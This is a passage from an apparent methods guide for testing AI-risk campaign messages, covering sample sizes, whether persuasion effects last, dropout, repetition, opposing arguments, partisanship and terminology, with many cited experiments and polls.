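Whether it's worth paying for 2,450 people per group depends on how much messages typically differ in their effects. Some of the best recent evidence comes from experiments on other political issues. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models hold short conversations with UK adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, animal welfare and democratic reform. In the second of two experiments, which collected 9,950 responses, they compared eight strategies, including giving people facts, stirring their emotions and having them plan when and how to act.

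The effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. On the invented scale above, that would be half a point for the worst strategy and about 6 points for the best. If the eight strategies were evenly spaced, each would be about 0.8 points better than the next, and detecting the difference between two adjacent strategies would require roughly 15,000 people per group. An experiment of ordinary size can distinguish a good message from an ineffective one, but it will rarely identify the best of several good ones.

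If a campaign tests ten equally persuasive messages on 613 readers each, chance alone will typically put the top message about 3 points above the bottom one, and the winner's score will be about 1.5 points too high. The campaign can correct for this by retesting the best two or three messages on new people and estimating their effects from the second test alone. If those messages perform equally well, it can choose between them on other grounds, such as accuracy or which one its supporters are happy to repeat.

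The eight strategies differed even less in how many people they got to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that getting people to engage at all may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique. This is a reason for an AI risk campaign with a limited budget to run a modest test to rule out bad messages, then spend the rest of its money on reaching people.

### From opinions to actions

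All the AI risk results so far are answers to survey questions. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article doesn't report the result. Hackenburg and colleagues measured both attitudes and actions. Their experiments are the best available check on whether a change in attitude predicts action, although none of their messages was about AI risk.

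To count as having signed a petition, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and submit the form. A control group talked to an AI model about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations, which lasted seven minutes on average, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also increased both support for the petitions and donations to the organisations behind them.

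On average, the conversations changed both opinions and behaviour, but the versions that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, which combined five AI models with three types of conversation, the effects on support and on signing had a correlation of 0.05 across the 15 combinations. In the second, the correlation across the eight strategies was 0.18. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures (+16.2 points). A strategy that let the AI model draw on all the others got the most signatures (+23.7), followed by having people plan how they would act (+21.2).

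Eight or 15 data points are too few to establish that the two effects are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.6 to +0.8, and for the correlation of 0.05 from about −0.5 to +0.5. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation in signatures for attitudes to predict. The safer conclusion is that campaigners can't rely on a test of attitudes alone to pick the message that gets the most people to act.

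Their exploratory analyses suggest why. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. If people respond to messages about AI risk in the same way, an experiment on the general public mixes persuading sceptics with getting supporters to act. A message that explains how an AI system broke out of its test environment might win over sceptics, while supporters may only need to know which legislator to write to and when the vote is. A campaign could sort participants by their existing views, then judge messages by whether they change the opinions of the unconvinced and whether they lead supporters to act.

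Measuring action takes more people. If 10% of one group and 12% of another would sign a petition, detecting the difference with the same 80% power requires about 3,840 people per group. A campaign that can afford 8,000 participants can compare two messages. If it tested ten, it would have 800 people per group, and the number of signatures would hardly help it choose the best message.

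## Measuring whether an effect lasts

Experiments on AI risk messages usually measure opinions within minutes of people seeing the message. A campaign needs people to still hold those opinions weeks or months later, when a bill comes up or an election takes place.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up so far of conversations with AI persuaders, which found that most of the effect had gone. UK adults rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, then rated it again. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to professional canvassers and champion debaters. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people again rated the policies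 they had discussed five to ten months earlier.

| | Effect right after | Effect 5–10 months later | 95% confidence interval | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

The humans' effect was no longer detectable, but the interval is wide enough that a quarter of the effect could have survived. The shares of 14% and 5% may therefore not really differ. AI remained more persuasive, by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, but they analysed it with the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments.

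In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional canvassers did. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. A lasting effect matters less to a campaign that can collect a signature or donation immediately than to one that needs a vote months later.

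None of these experiments was designed to test warnings about AI. No published experiment appears to have followed both the readers of an AI risk message and a control group for even a week.

The closest thing to a long-term test is a set of interviews from February and March 2022, in which Vael Gates asked 97 AI researchers what they thought of arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. According to Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews*, 51% reported five to six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% reported that it had caused them to take new actions at work. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* gives the wording of the emailed question, "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" A researcher who had become more sceptical could truthfully answer yes. Asking for the same rating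 of the danger before, right after and six months after the interview would have shown which way people moved. Some researchers may also have said yes out of politeness, since the email came from the interviewer, and there was no control group.

### Running the follow-up

A follow-up test of an AI risk message has four steps:

1. Ask people how much they support AI safety rules, ideally a few days before they see the message.
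2. Randomly assign them to read the message or an unrelated text of similar length, and ask again.
3. Repeat the question after about a week, a month and several months, in every group.
4. Compare how many people in each group came back, and who they were.

Asking people to explain a belief before they rate it can lower the rating, because explaining a belief can expose gaps in it. For this reason, *Just the Facts* (2026) varied whether people rated their belief before or after explaining it in experiments on conspiracy beliefs. A tester who wants people to describe their worries about AI in their own words should therefore put the rating and the open question in the same order for everyone.

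The control group is easy to neglect months later, when each extra interview costs money and these people never saw the message. An experiment on myths about psychology illustrates why researchers still need them. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 people who believed at least one such myth, for instance that we use only 10% of our brains. They randomly assigned each person to discuss their most strongly held myth with an AI model that argued against it, read a textbook-style passage on it, or chat with an AI model about an unrelated topic. Participants rated the myth from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). These are the averages for people who completed all four surveys:

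| Group | Before | Right after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI argued against the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

Without the last row, the AI conversation would seem to have lowered belief by 34 points after two months. But belief also fell by 14 points among people who had chatted about cats and dogs, firefighters or health care. Regression to the mean probably explains part of that drop. The researchers picked each person's highest-rated myth out of 16, and some of those ratings were high by chance, so they tended to be lower the next time. Answering the same survey repeatedly may also have made people doubt the statements.

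A measured effect can also shrink because the control group changes its mind. The difference between the AI group and the control group fell from 33 points to 18. About two-thirds of that drop came from the control group believing the myths less, and only one-third from the AI group believing them again. Similarly, if news reports persuade the control group to support AI safety rules, a warning's measured effect will shrink even if none of its readers change their minds back. The warning would still have persuaded people earlier than the news did, which matters if a vote takes place in between.

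People are less likely to repeat their earlier answers just to be consistent if the follow-up is presented as an unrelated study. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) did this after at least four weeks. Researchers who do this have to wait until the follow-up is over before giving any debriefing that reveals the purpose. In *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI measured how GPT-4o's political conversations and audio clips affected people a week later, and waited until the end of the second survey to play them clips supporting the other side.

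Repeating the same questions can make an effect seem to last when it doesn't. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested in three countries whether people who had received help with fact-checking were still better at telling true claims from false ones a week later. In the US, an apparent lasting benefit came from people seeing some of the same claims twice. The follow-up to an AI risk message should therefore include a question that wasn't in the first survey, such as whether people support a safety law that neither the message nor the earlier questions mentioned.

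An effect can also last even if no argument convinced anyone. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Nearly nine days later, the numbers still shifted people's estimates of the chance of a recession by 4.7 percentage points, though the effect had decayed. Similarly, if a message quotes an expert who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 20%, readers who still give higher estimates than the control group a week later may just be remembering the number. This is less likely to affect their answers to a question about policy.

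### Who comes back

Return rates vary a lot, and not only with the length of the delay. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 84% of participants came back after a week. The polarisation study got 82% back after at least four weeks, and Corbett and Tangen got 87% back after two months. Only 73% returned for the anchoring follow-up, even though it began within days. Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed about 69% of their participants after five to ten months.

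Any dropout makes the results less precise, and dropout that is uneven between groups can also make them wrong. If an extinction message annoys sceptics so much that they ignore the next survey invitation, the remaining readers will look more persuaded than the control group even if the message changed nobody's mind.

In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, 8% of the textbook group had dropped out after two months, compared with 11% of the group that discussed its myth with AI and 20% of the control group. Chance alone would produce differences that large only about 1.4% of the time. The people who left had started with beliefs about as strong as those of the people who stayed. That is reassuring, but those who left could still have reacted differently to the intervention.

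A stricter check is to calculate the most that the uneven losses could have changed the result. Suppose 80% of a message's readers return but only 70% of the control group. One in eight of the returning readers would then have dropped out if assigned to the control group. The researchers can't tell which ones, so they calculate the effect twice, once without the most supportive eighth of returning readers and once without the least supportive eighth.

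With a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale, each removal moves the readers' average by about 6 points. If the measured effect was 3 points, the true one could be anywhere from about −3 to +9, before counting sampling error. A ten-percentage-point gap in return rates can therefore make a test of a small effect inconclusive, however many people took part. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, AI's advantage over human persuaders held up under a check of this kind.

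To limit dropout, testers can pay more for the follow-up than for the first survey and send every group the same invitations and reminders. They should also invite people who skipped the one-week survey to the one-month survey, because otherwise everyone missing from the first will also be missing from the second.

### How quickly effects fade

Researchers should calculate retention using only the people who returned, for both the immediate and the later effect. If the message worked better on them than on those who dropped out, dividing their later effect by everyone's immediate effect would overstate retention.

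Retention also has to be read together with the size of the initial effect. A message that raises support by 10 points and retains a fifth of that has a larger lasting effect (2 points) than one that raises support by 1 point and retains all of it.

Several experiments let us calculate retention over periods from two weeks to ten months. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to persuade Americans that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Of the 5,198 participants, some talked to a chatbot, some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described students who couldn't afford college, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Five weeks later, 3,412 of the participants answered the questions again.

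*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) followed up with UK adults a month after GPT-4o had argued with them about political issues. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether talking to an AI model could make 400 people more willing to admit they might be wrong.

| Experiment | What people did | Delay | Retention |
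|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Reflected on their own thinking with AI | 14 days | 102% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Discussed politics with AI | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Discussed immigration with AI | 5 weeks | 57% |
| | Watched a video on immigration | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Corbett and Tangen | Discussed a myth with AI | 2 months | 55% |
| | Read a textbook passage about a myth | 2 months | 44% |
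| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Discussed politics with AI | 5–10 months | 14% |
| | Discussed politics with a human | 5–10 months | 5% |

(The figures for Chen and colleagues and for Corbett and Tangen are calculated from their published effects. Corbett and Tangen's immediate effects include some people who later dropped out.)

The percentages are less exact than they look. The humility experiment detected no decay, but its confidence interval includes both losing half the effect and growing by half. Chen and colleagues' 57% comes from an average of three questions about immigration policy. Their effect on the share of people who supported lower tuition fees fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so only roughly 38% of it remained. The choice of outcome therefore made more difference than the choice between a chatbot and a video. A campaign that compares two messages' retention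 needs to measure both in the same way.

Some effects fade much sooner. In *Synthetic Contact*, Democrats who spent five minutes talking to a chatbot about how Republicans think felt warmer towards Republicans, but most of this effect was gone after a week.

Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, found the same with real advertisements. They randomly assigned when and how heavily about $2 million of television and radio ads for Governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign would run in Texas media markets. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised evaluations, support for Perry was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the ads ran. The ads' effect on support the following week was −0.17 points.

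In Coppock, Ekins and Kirby's *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), reading one of five newspaper opinion articles moved people's opinions on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month.

The two experiments differed in almost everything, so comparing them doesn't show that the effects of arguments last longer than those of advertisements. Gerber and colleagues measured support for a politician during a campaign, while Coppock and colleagues measured opinions about policies, which rival advertisers may not have been trying to change that month. The three-minute immigration video also kept more than half of its effect for five weeks, so essays aren't the only messages with lasting effects. A video about AI safety laws resembles an advertisement in its format and the op-eds in its subject, which is policy,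 and nobody has measured how much of its effect would last.

Some campaigners have tried deep canvassing, which uses much longer conversations to encourage people to see an issue from someone else's point of view. Broockman and Kalla tested it on doorsteps in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). Costello, Pennycook and colleagues say in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants* that the method can durably reduce hostility to excluded groups but takes a lot of resources. Length alone doesn't guarantee a lasting effect, since *Synthetic Contact* cites single conversations between Democrats and Republicans whose effects had faded by a three-month follow-up.

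### Why the first weeks are the worst

A message's immediate effect probably has several parts that fade at different speeds. Right after reading about an AI system that broke out of its test environment, a participant may be alarmed, remember the details and suspect that the researchers want to hear that she is worried. The alarm and the suspicion may fade by the next day, and she may forget the details within weeks. But if the story made her conclude that companies can't be trusted to test their own systems, she may keep that opinion long after she has forgotten the story.

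In an invented example, a message raises support for safety tests by 10 points. Two of these are permanent, and the other eight halve every week.

| Weeks after the message | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in points | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

A campaign needs at least two follow-up surveys to see whether the decline is slowing. If it surveyed people only after one week, it would find 60% of the effect left. Assuming that the effect would keep shrinking by 40% a week, it would predict an effect of 0.2 points after eight weeks, less than a tenth of the true figure. If it surveyed people only after four weeks, it couldn't tell whether the remaining 2.5 points were about to vanish.

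The two Hackenburg experiments suggest that the decay slows over time. In the 2025 experiment, people kept about 40% of the effect after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% each month, only 1% would have been left after five months, but people in the 2026 experiment kept 14% after five to ten months. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different AI models and issues.

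An effect that lasts for months is also better evidence of persuasion than a larger effect measured immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that careless answers, or answers people think the researchers want to hear, can't easily explain an effect that lasts.

### When the same-day winner loses

If all messages kept the same share of their effects, testers could rank them on the day and skip the follow-up. If retention differs, the ranking can reverse, as in this invented example:

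| | Same-day effect | Retention after 60 days | Effect after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | +8 points | 20% | +1.6 points |
| Message B | +5 points | 50% | +2.5 points |

A frightening video might persuade more people on the day they see it, while a dull explanation of who currently checks AI systems might be more persuasive two months later. In that case, a campaign that needs signatures tonight should use the video, and one preparing for a vote in two months should use the explanation. A same-day test would lead the second campaign to choose the video, and testing more people would only make it more confident in the wrong choice.

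Proving that B is better takes a very large follow-up. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the sample-size formula for randomised experiments gives about 1,090 people per group to detect the 3-point gap on the first day and about 12,100 to detect the 0.9-point gap after 60 days. If the researchers also ask the question beforehand and the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, these numbers fall to about 390 and 4,360. If only 70% of people return, the researchers have to recruit about 6,220 per group to end up with 4,360, roughly 16 times the 390 needed for the same-day test.

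Even a correlation of 0.8 may be optimistic, because people's answers drift over two months. In Corbett and Tangen's pilot study, ratings of the same statement ten days apart had an average correlation of 0.73. At 0.73, the campaign would have to recruit about 8,000 people per group. Small differences in dropout also matter more. If 71% of one group and 70% of the other returned, the worst-case calculation could shift the comparison by about 0.9 points, which is the entire gap.

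### How far to trust a same-day ranking

Message B overtakes message A only if B's retention exceeds A's by a larger factor than A's same-day effect exceeds B's. In the example, A's same-day effect was 1.6 times as large as B's, so B's retention had to be more than 1.6 times as high as A's. If the same-day effects were 8 points for A and 2 for B, B's retention would have to be more than four times A's. If they were 8 and 7 points, 15% higher retention would be enough.

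Few experiments have followed two kinds of persuasion side by side, and in none of them did the initially weaker kind overtake the stronger. AI persuaders were ahead of humans immediately and still ahead months later. The AI that argued against psychology myths beat the textbook passage by 10 points immediately, 12 after ten days and 8 after two months, although the last difference was not statistically significant. The chatbot and the immigration video were about equally persuasive both times. In all three comparisons, the side that started ahead appeared to keep at least as large a share of its effect as the other side did.

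That's mildly encouraging, but most of these comparisons were between a conversation and something else, or between kinds of persuaders. A campaign on AI risk more often chooses between two texts of the same length, such as one about jobs and one about extinction. There is no evidence on whether their effects fade at the same rate.

A same-day test is therefore good enough to discard messages that do nothing or backfire. A big lead is a fair reason to prefer one message, but a lead of a point or two is very weak evidence of which message will be ahead in two months. A campaign can learn more about this with fewer than 12,000 participants.

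The biggest reduction in sample size comes from not requiring statistical significance. A campaign that has to use one of two messages anyway only needs a good chance of picking the better one. In the invented example, with a correlation of 0.8 and 1,000 people per group returning after 60 days, message B would come out ahead about 91% of the time. Getting that many people to return would require recruiting about 1,430 per group, instead of 6,220. The campaign couldn't claim to have proved anything, but it would usually choose correctly, and its mistakes would be most common when the two messages were nearly equal and the choice hardly mattered.

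After a same-day test of ten messages, it can also shortlist three and re-contact only the control group and the people who read those three. As with a shortlist from MaxDiff, the three should differ in kind, since the effects of similar messages would probably fade at similar rates.

Averaging the answers to several questions gives a less noisy measure than asking one. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three ratings of each policy, and Chen and colleagues averaged the answers to three questions about immigration. A study of AI messages could ask about support for safety tests, incident reporting and a power to block dangerous releases. The extra questions take seconds to answer and need no extra participants.

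Researchers sometimes calculate a "persistence coefficient", which describes how closely people's beliefs at follow-up match the change they showed right after the message. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports one alongside an ordinary comparison of groups, and warns that it isn't a causal effect. People whose beliefs changed a lot right after the message may have been ready to change their minds anyway. The coefficient can suggest whether individual changes tend to last, but it can't replace the comparison with the control group.

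An organisation that is already buying advertising can test whether an effect lasts without surveying anyone twice. Like Gerber and colleagues, it can randomly choose which areas get the advertisements first, then run the same opinion poll everywhere during the campaign and for several weeks after it. People also see the message as they normally would, without paying full attention. The number of areas limits this design more than the number of people polled, so it suits a national campaign better than a local one.

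If there is money for only one follow-up survey, a month is a sensible delay. Much of the early decline in the effect should be over by then, and in studies with about that delay, between two-thirds and four-fifths of participants still took the follow-up survey.

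## How repetition, opponents and events change a message's effect

In most message tests, people read one text once and see no opposing argument. In a real campaign, supporters repeat the message for months and opponents answer it. Politicians adopt its words or mock them, and news about AI makes its claims easier or harder to believe. All of this can change a message's effect, in addition to the fading that follows a single reading.

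### Repetition and the charge of crying wolf

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. The second showing raised belief the most, and later ones added less and less.

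Cacioppo and Petty (1979) had students hear an argument for higher university spending one, three or five times. Agreement rose and then fell as the number of repetitions increased. They proposed that a few repetitions help people take in the argument, while more give them time to get bored and think of objections. No published experiment appears to have randomly varied how often people see a warning about AI, so nobody knows how many repetitions would persuade people most.

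Warnings about the future can also lose credibility if nothing seems to happen. At a conference in late 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf" problem, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". The investor Sarah Guo said at the same event that people had once feared trains and electricity in the same way.

The reply to Guo is that those fears were about smaller harms. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers protested after overhead wires killed a workman, but no body of experts predicted human extinction. The reply to Roose is that critics rarely cite a specific prediction that failed. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement gave no date. That year, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be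 proved wrong before 2043. OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared misuse such as disinformation.

These replies are mostly right about the record, but they don't solve the problem for a campaign. Few listeners check who predicted what, and they can't tell whether a warning with no date has failed. Some policy proposals made the problem worse by setting their thresholds so low that they covered models already in use. A listener could easily mistake a proposed rule for a prediction of disaster without it.

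The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather forecasting. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the recent rate of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to treat roads against ice. Reducing false alarms made them only slightly more likely to follow the advice, while adding the probability of frost helped more. Campaigners could similarly say "a serious chance" instead of "will", and name developments that would make them less worried. The comparison is limited because people find out within an hour whether a tornado warning was right.

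### When an opponent answers

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman report two experiments in which people received opposing messages either together or separated by days or weeks. One experiment used messages about the Patriot Act, which expanded US surveillance powers after the September 2001 attacks. Some of these messages stressed terrorism and others stressed civil liberties.

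Opposing messages that people received together cancelled each other out. When time passed between them, most people's opinions followed the more recent message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who weighed the information carefully as they received it had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had read first.

In an invented example, a warning raises support for safety tests by 8 points, an opponent's reply lowers it by 6, and each effect halves in a month. These are the results on the day the last message arrives:

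| Order | Net effect on support |
|---|---|
| Both on the same day | 8 − 6 = +2 |
| Warning first, reply a month later | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Reply first, warning a month later | 8 − 3 = +5 |

A single-exposure test would show +8 in every case. A campaign that can afford only one burst of advertising before a vote should usually run it late. Running it early makes more sense if the message gets people to think hard enough to form a stable opinion.

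Competition with China is probably the most important argument to include in a test. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development on the grounds that China would gain an advantage, and the CBS News survey found that most Americans want to develop AI faster than China. But Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

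That question left out the possibility that being careful might mean falling behind, so caution seemed to have little downside. A September 2026 poll by the research firm Public First for Politico included this trade-off. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that almost half of Trump's voters thought the US shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

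Other opponents say that regulation would hold back the technology. According to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, AI companies' fears about state laws prompted a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws, which the US Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Opponents can also argue that companies will regulate themselves, or dismiss the warnings altogether, as Trump has.

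To test a message against one of these replies, researchers need five groups. One sees neither text, one sees only the message, one sees only the reply, and the other two see both texts two weeks apart, in opposite orders. Everyone answers the same questions at the end. The reply should be the best one available, ideally written by someone who believes it, because campaigners who write it themselves will be tempted to make it weak.

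### Has AI become a partisan issue?

An argument can also lose half its audience if people associate it with one political party. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why this hadn't happened with AI. They published the paper in March 2026 but surveyed their 11,418 participants in the US, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024.

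The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three fictitious political statements about automation and AI, or none. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and the balanced one combined the two. Each also promised matching policies. These are the differences from the control group, in percentage points:

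| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear effect |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The balanced statement's effect on intervention is almost exactly the sum of the other two statements' effects (6.7 − 2.6 = 4.1), which fits Chong and Druckman's finding that opposing arguments offset each other when people receive them together. The pattern doesn't hold for mentions of job losses, where the sum would be 9.2.

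Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise. The table supports this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not for the pessimistic one, which is the closest to a campaign's warning. A bigger concern for campaigners is that opponents may be able to discourage people from signing just by giving them reasons to be unsure. That is uncertain too, because the researchers could compare the statements only by whether people said they would sign. About 43% of all participants said they would, but around 3% did, and the researchers couldn't link the real signatures to the statements.

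The statements mostly changed the minds of people who had leaned toward the opposite view, and their effects didn't differ significantly by political ideology. Battiston and colleagues argue that parties therefore have little to gain from taking extreme positions on AI, especially while nobody knows who will benefit from it and who will be harmed.

But the statements came from a fictional politician. People may react very differently to the same argument from a leader they already admire or despise, and the experiment can't show how their reactions would differ.

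The study is also one of the few on AI warnings to include a follow-up. About two months later, 2,991 participants answered again, and the researchers found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80). But if the groups returned at equal rates, the comparison between the pessimistic statement and the control group had a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the follow-up would probably have missed an effect half as large as the original.

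Since then, American opinion has moved. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, counting independents who lean towards a party:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
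| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

In 2021, Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats. That gap had closed by June 2025, and Clearer Thinking's survey that October found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. By June 2026, before that summer's incidents, a new gap was visible, with Democrats more concerned. Most of the change since 2023 came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points.

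The partisan gaps in autumn polls are often larger. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in mid-September. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports AP-NORC's finding that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 58% of people on the left and 44% on the right, grouped by their 2024 votes, wanted a pause in AI development in Politico's poll.

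Battiston and colleagues' description of the issue as not strongly polarised therefore fits Americans' worries less well than it did in 2024, but it fits their policy views better than their worries. Similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority, and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause, while 40% wanted development to continue. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. In September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon headlined the same forum on AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

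Outside the US, Politico's poll covered Germany but not Italy. IRTAFAX reports that wariness of rapid AI development was common among supporters of different parties in Europe and Canada, and political differences were clearer in the US. Battiston and colleagues' conclusion may well still hold in Germany.

### How officials changed their terms

Governments have renamed their AI bodies for reasons they have only partly explained. In February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Many observers guessed that Britain also wanted to please the Trump administration. Three days before the change, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris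 that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. The timing fits the observers' guess, but ministers didn't give pleasing the administration as a reason.

In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security". The word "security" thus drew suspicion in Washington a few months after the British government had favored it. A campaign that replaces "safety" with "security" to win over Republicans shouldn't assume that the new word is neutral.

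The public doesn't necessarily dislike a word that officials have dropped. A year after the US renaming, most Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll still favoured mandatory safety testing. In September 2026, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to a Quinnipiac University poll.

That month, technology executives signed a self-policing agreement at the White House called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The White House might have been expected to avoid that term, and there seems to be no public explanation for the choice. One guess is that "super" makes the technology sound like an American achievement. Sanders, meanwhile, had proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Since one side promotes the word and the other uses it in a proposed ban, it may not become either party's slogan, but listeners will need to hear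 more than the word to know what a speaker wants.

Company leaders chose a milder verb, "pace". After current and former employees of Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Blaze reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk also agreed that it was time to pace development. "Pacing" could mean anything from a brief delay to years of restrictions. That vagueness may have helped rivals to agree, though this is a guess. Polls have asked about "pausing", "slowing down" and being "careful", so there is no good evidence of how much of a slowdown the public would want if it supported "pacing".

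### Lessons from "climate change"

Climate campaigners and their opponents have argued about terms for much longer. In a 2002 memo, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to say "climate change" because it was "less frightening" than "global warming". One focus group participant had said "climate change" sounded like going from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale.

Villar and Krosnick (2011), in *Global warming vs. climate change, taxes vs. prices*, tested his advice by randomly varying the term in a national survey. Americans as a whole rated the problem equally serious under either name. Democrats rated "global warming" as more serious, but Republicans, whose politicians the memo was advising, rated "climate change" as more serious. A similar experiment in 31 European countries found no difference between the terms.

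The term had a larger effect on whether people believed the problem existed. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, asked 2,267 Americans about one or the other:

| | Believe in "global warming" | Believe in "climate change" |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% |

The gap between the parties was 43 points with "global warming" and 26 with "climate change", so a pollster could make the country look much more divided by choosing "global warming". However, the question also described temperatures as "going up" in the "global warming" version and "changing" in the "climate change" version. A Republican who thought the climate was changing but not warming could answer the two versions differently without contradiction.

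Some campaigners and newspapers have switched to "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" to convey urgency. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to answer questions about one of several terms. People were more familiar with, and more concerned about, "climate change" and "global warming" than "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". Goldwert, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested ten terms on 6,132 people in 63 countries, and the choice of term made no detectable difference to people's willingness to take climate action.

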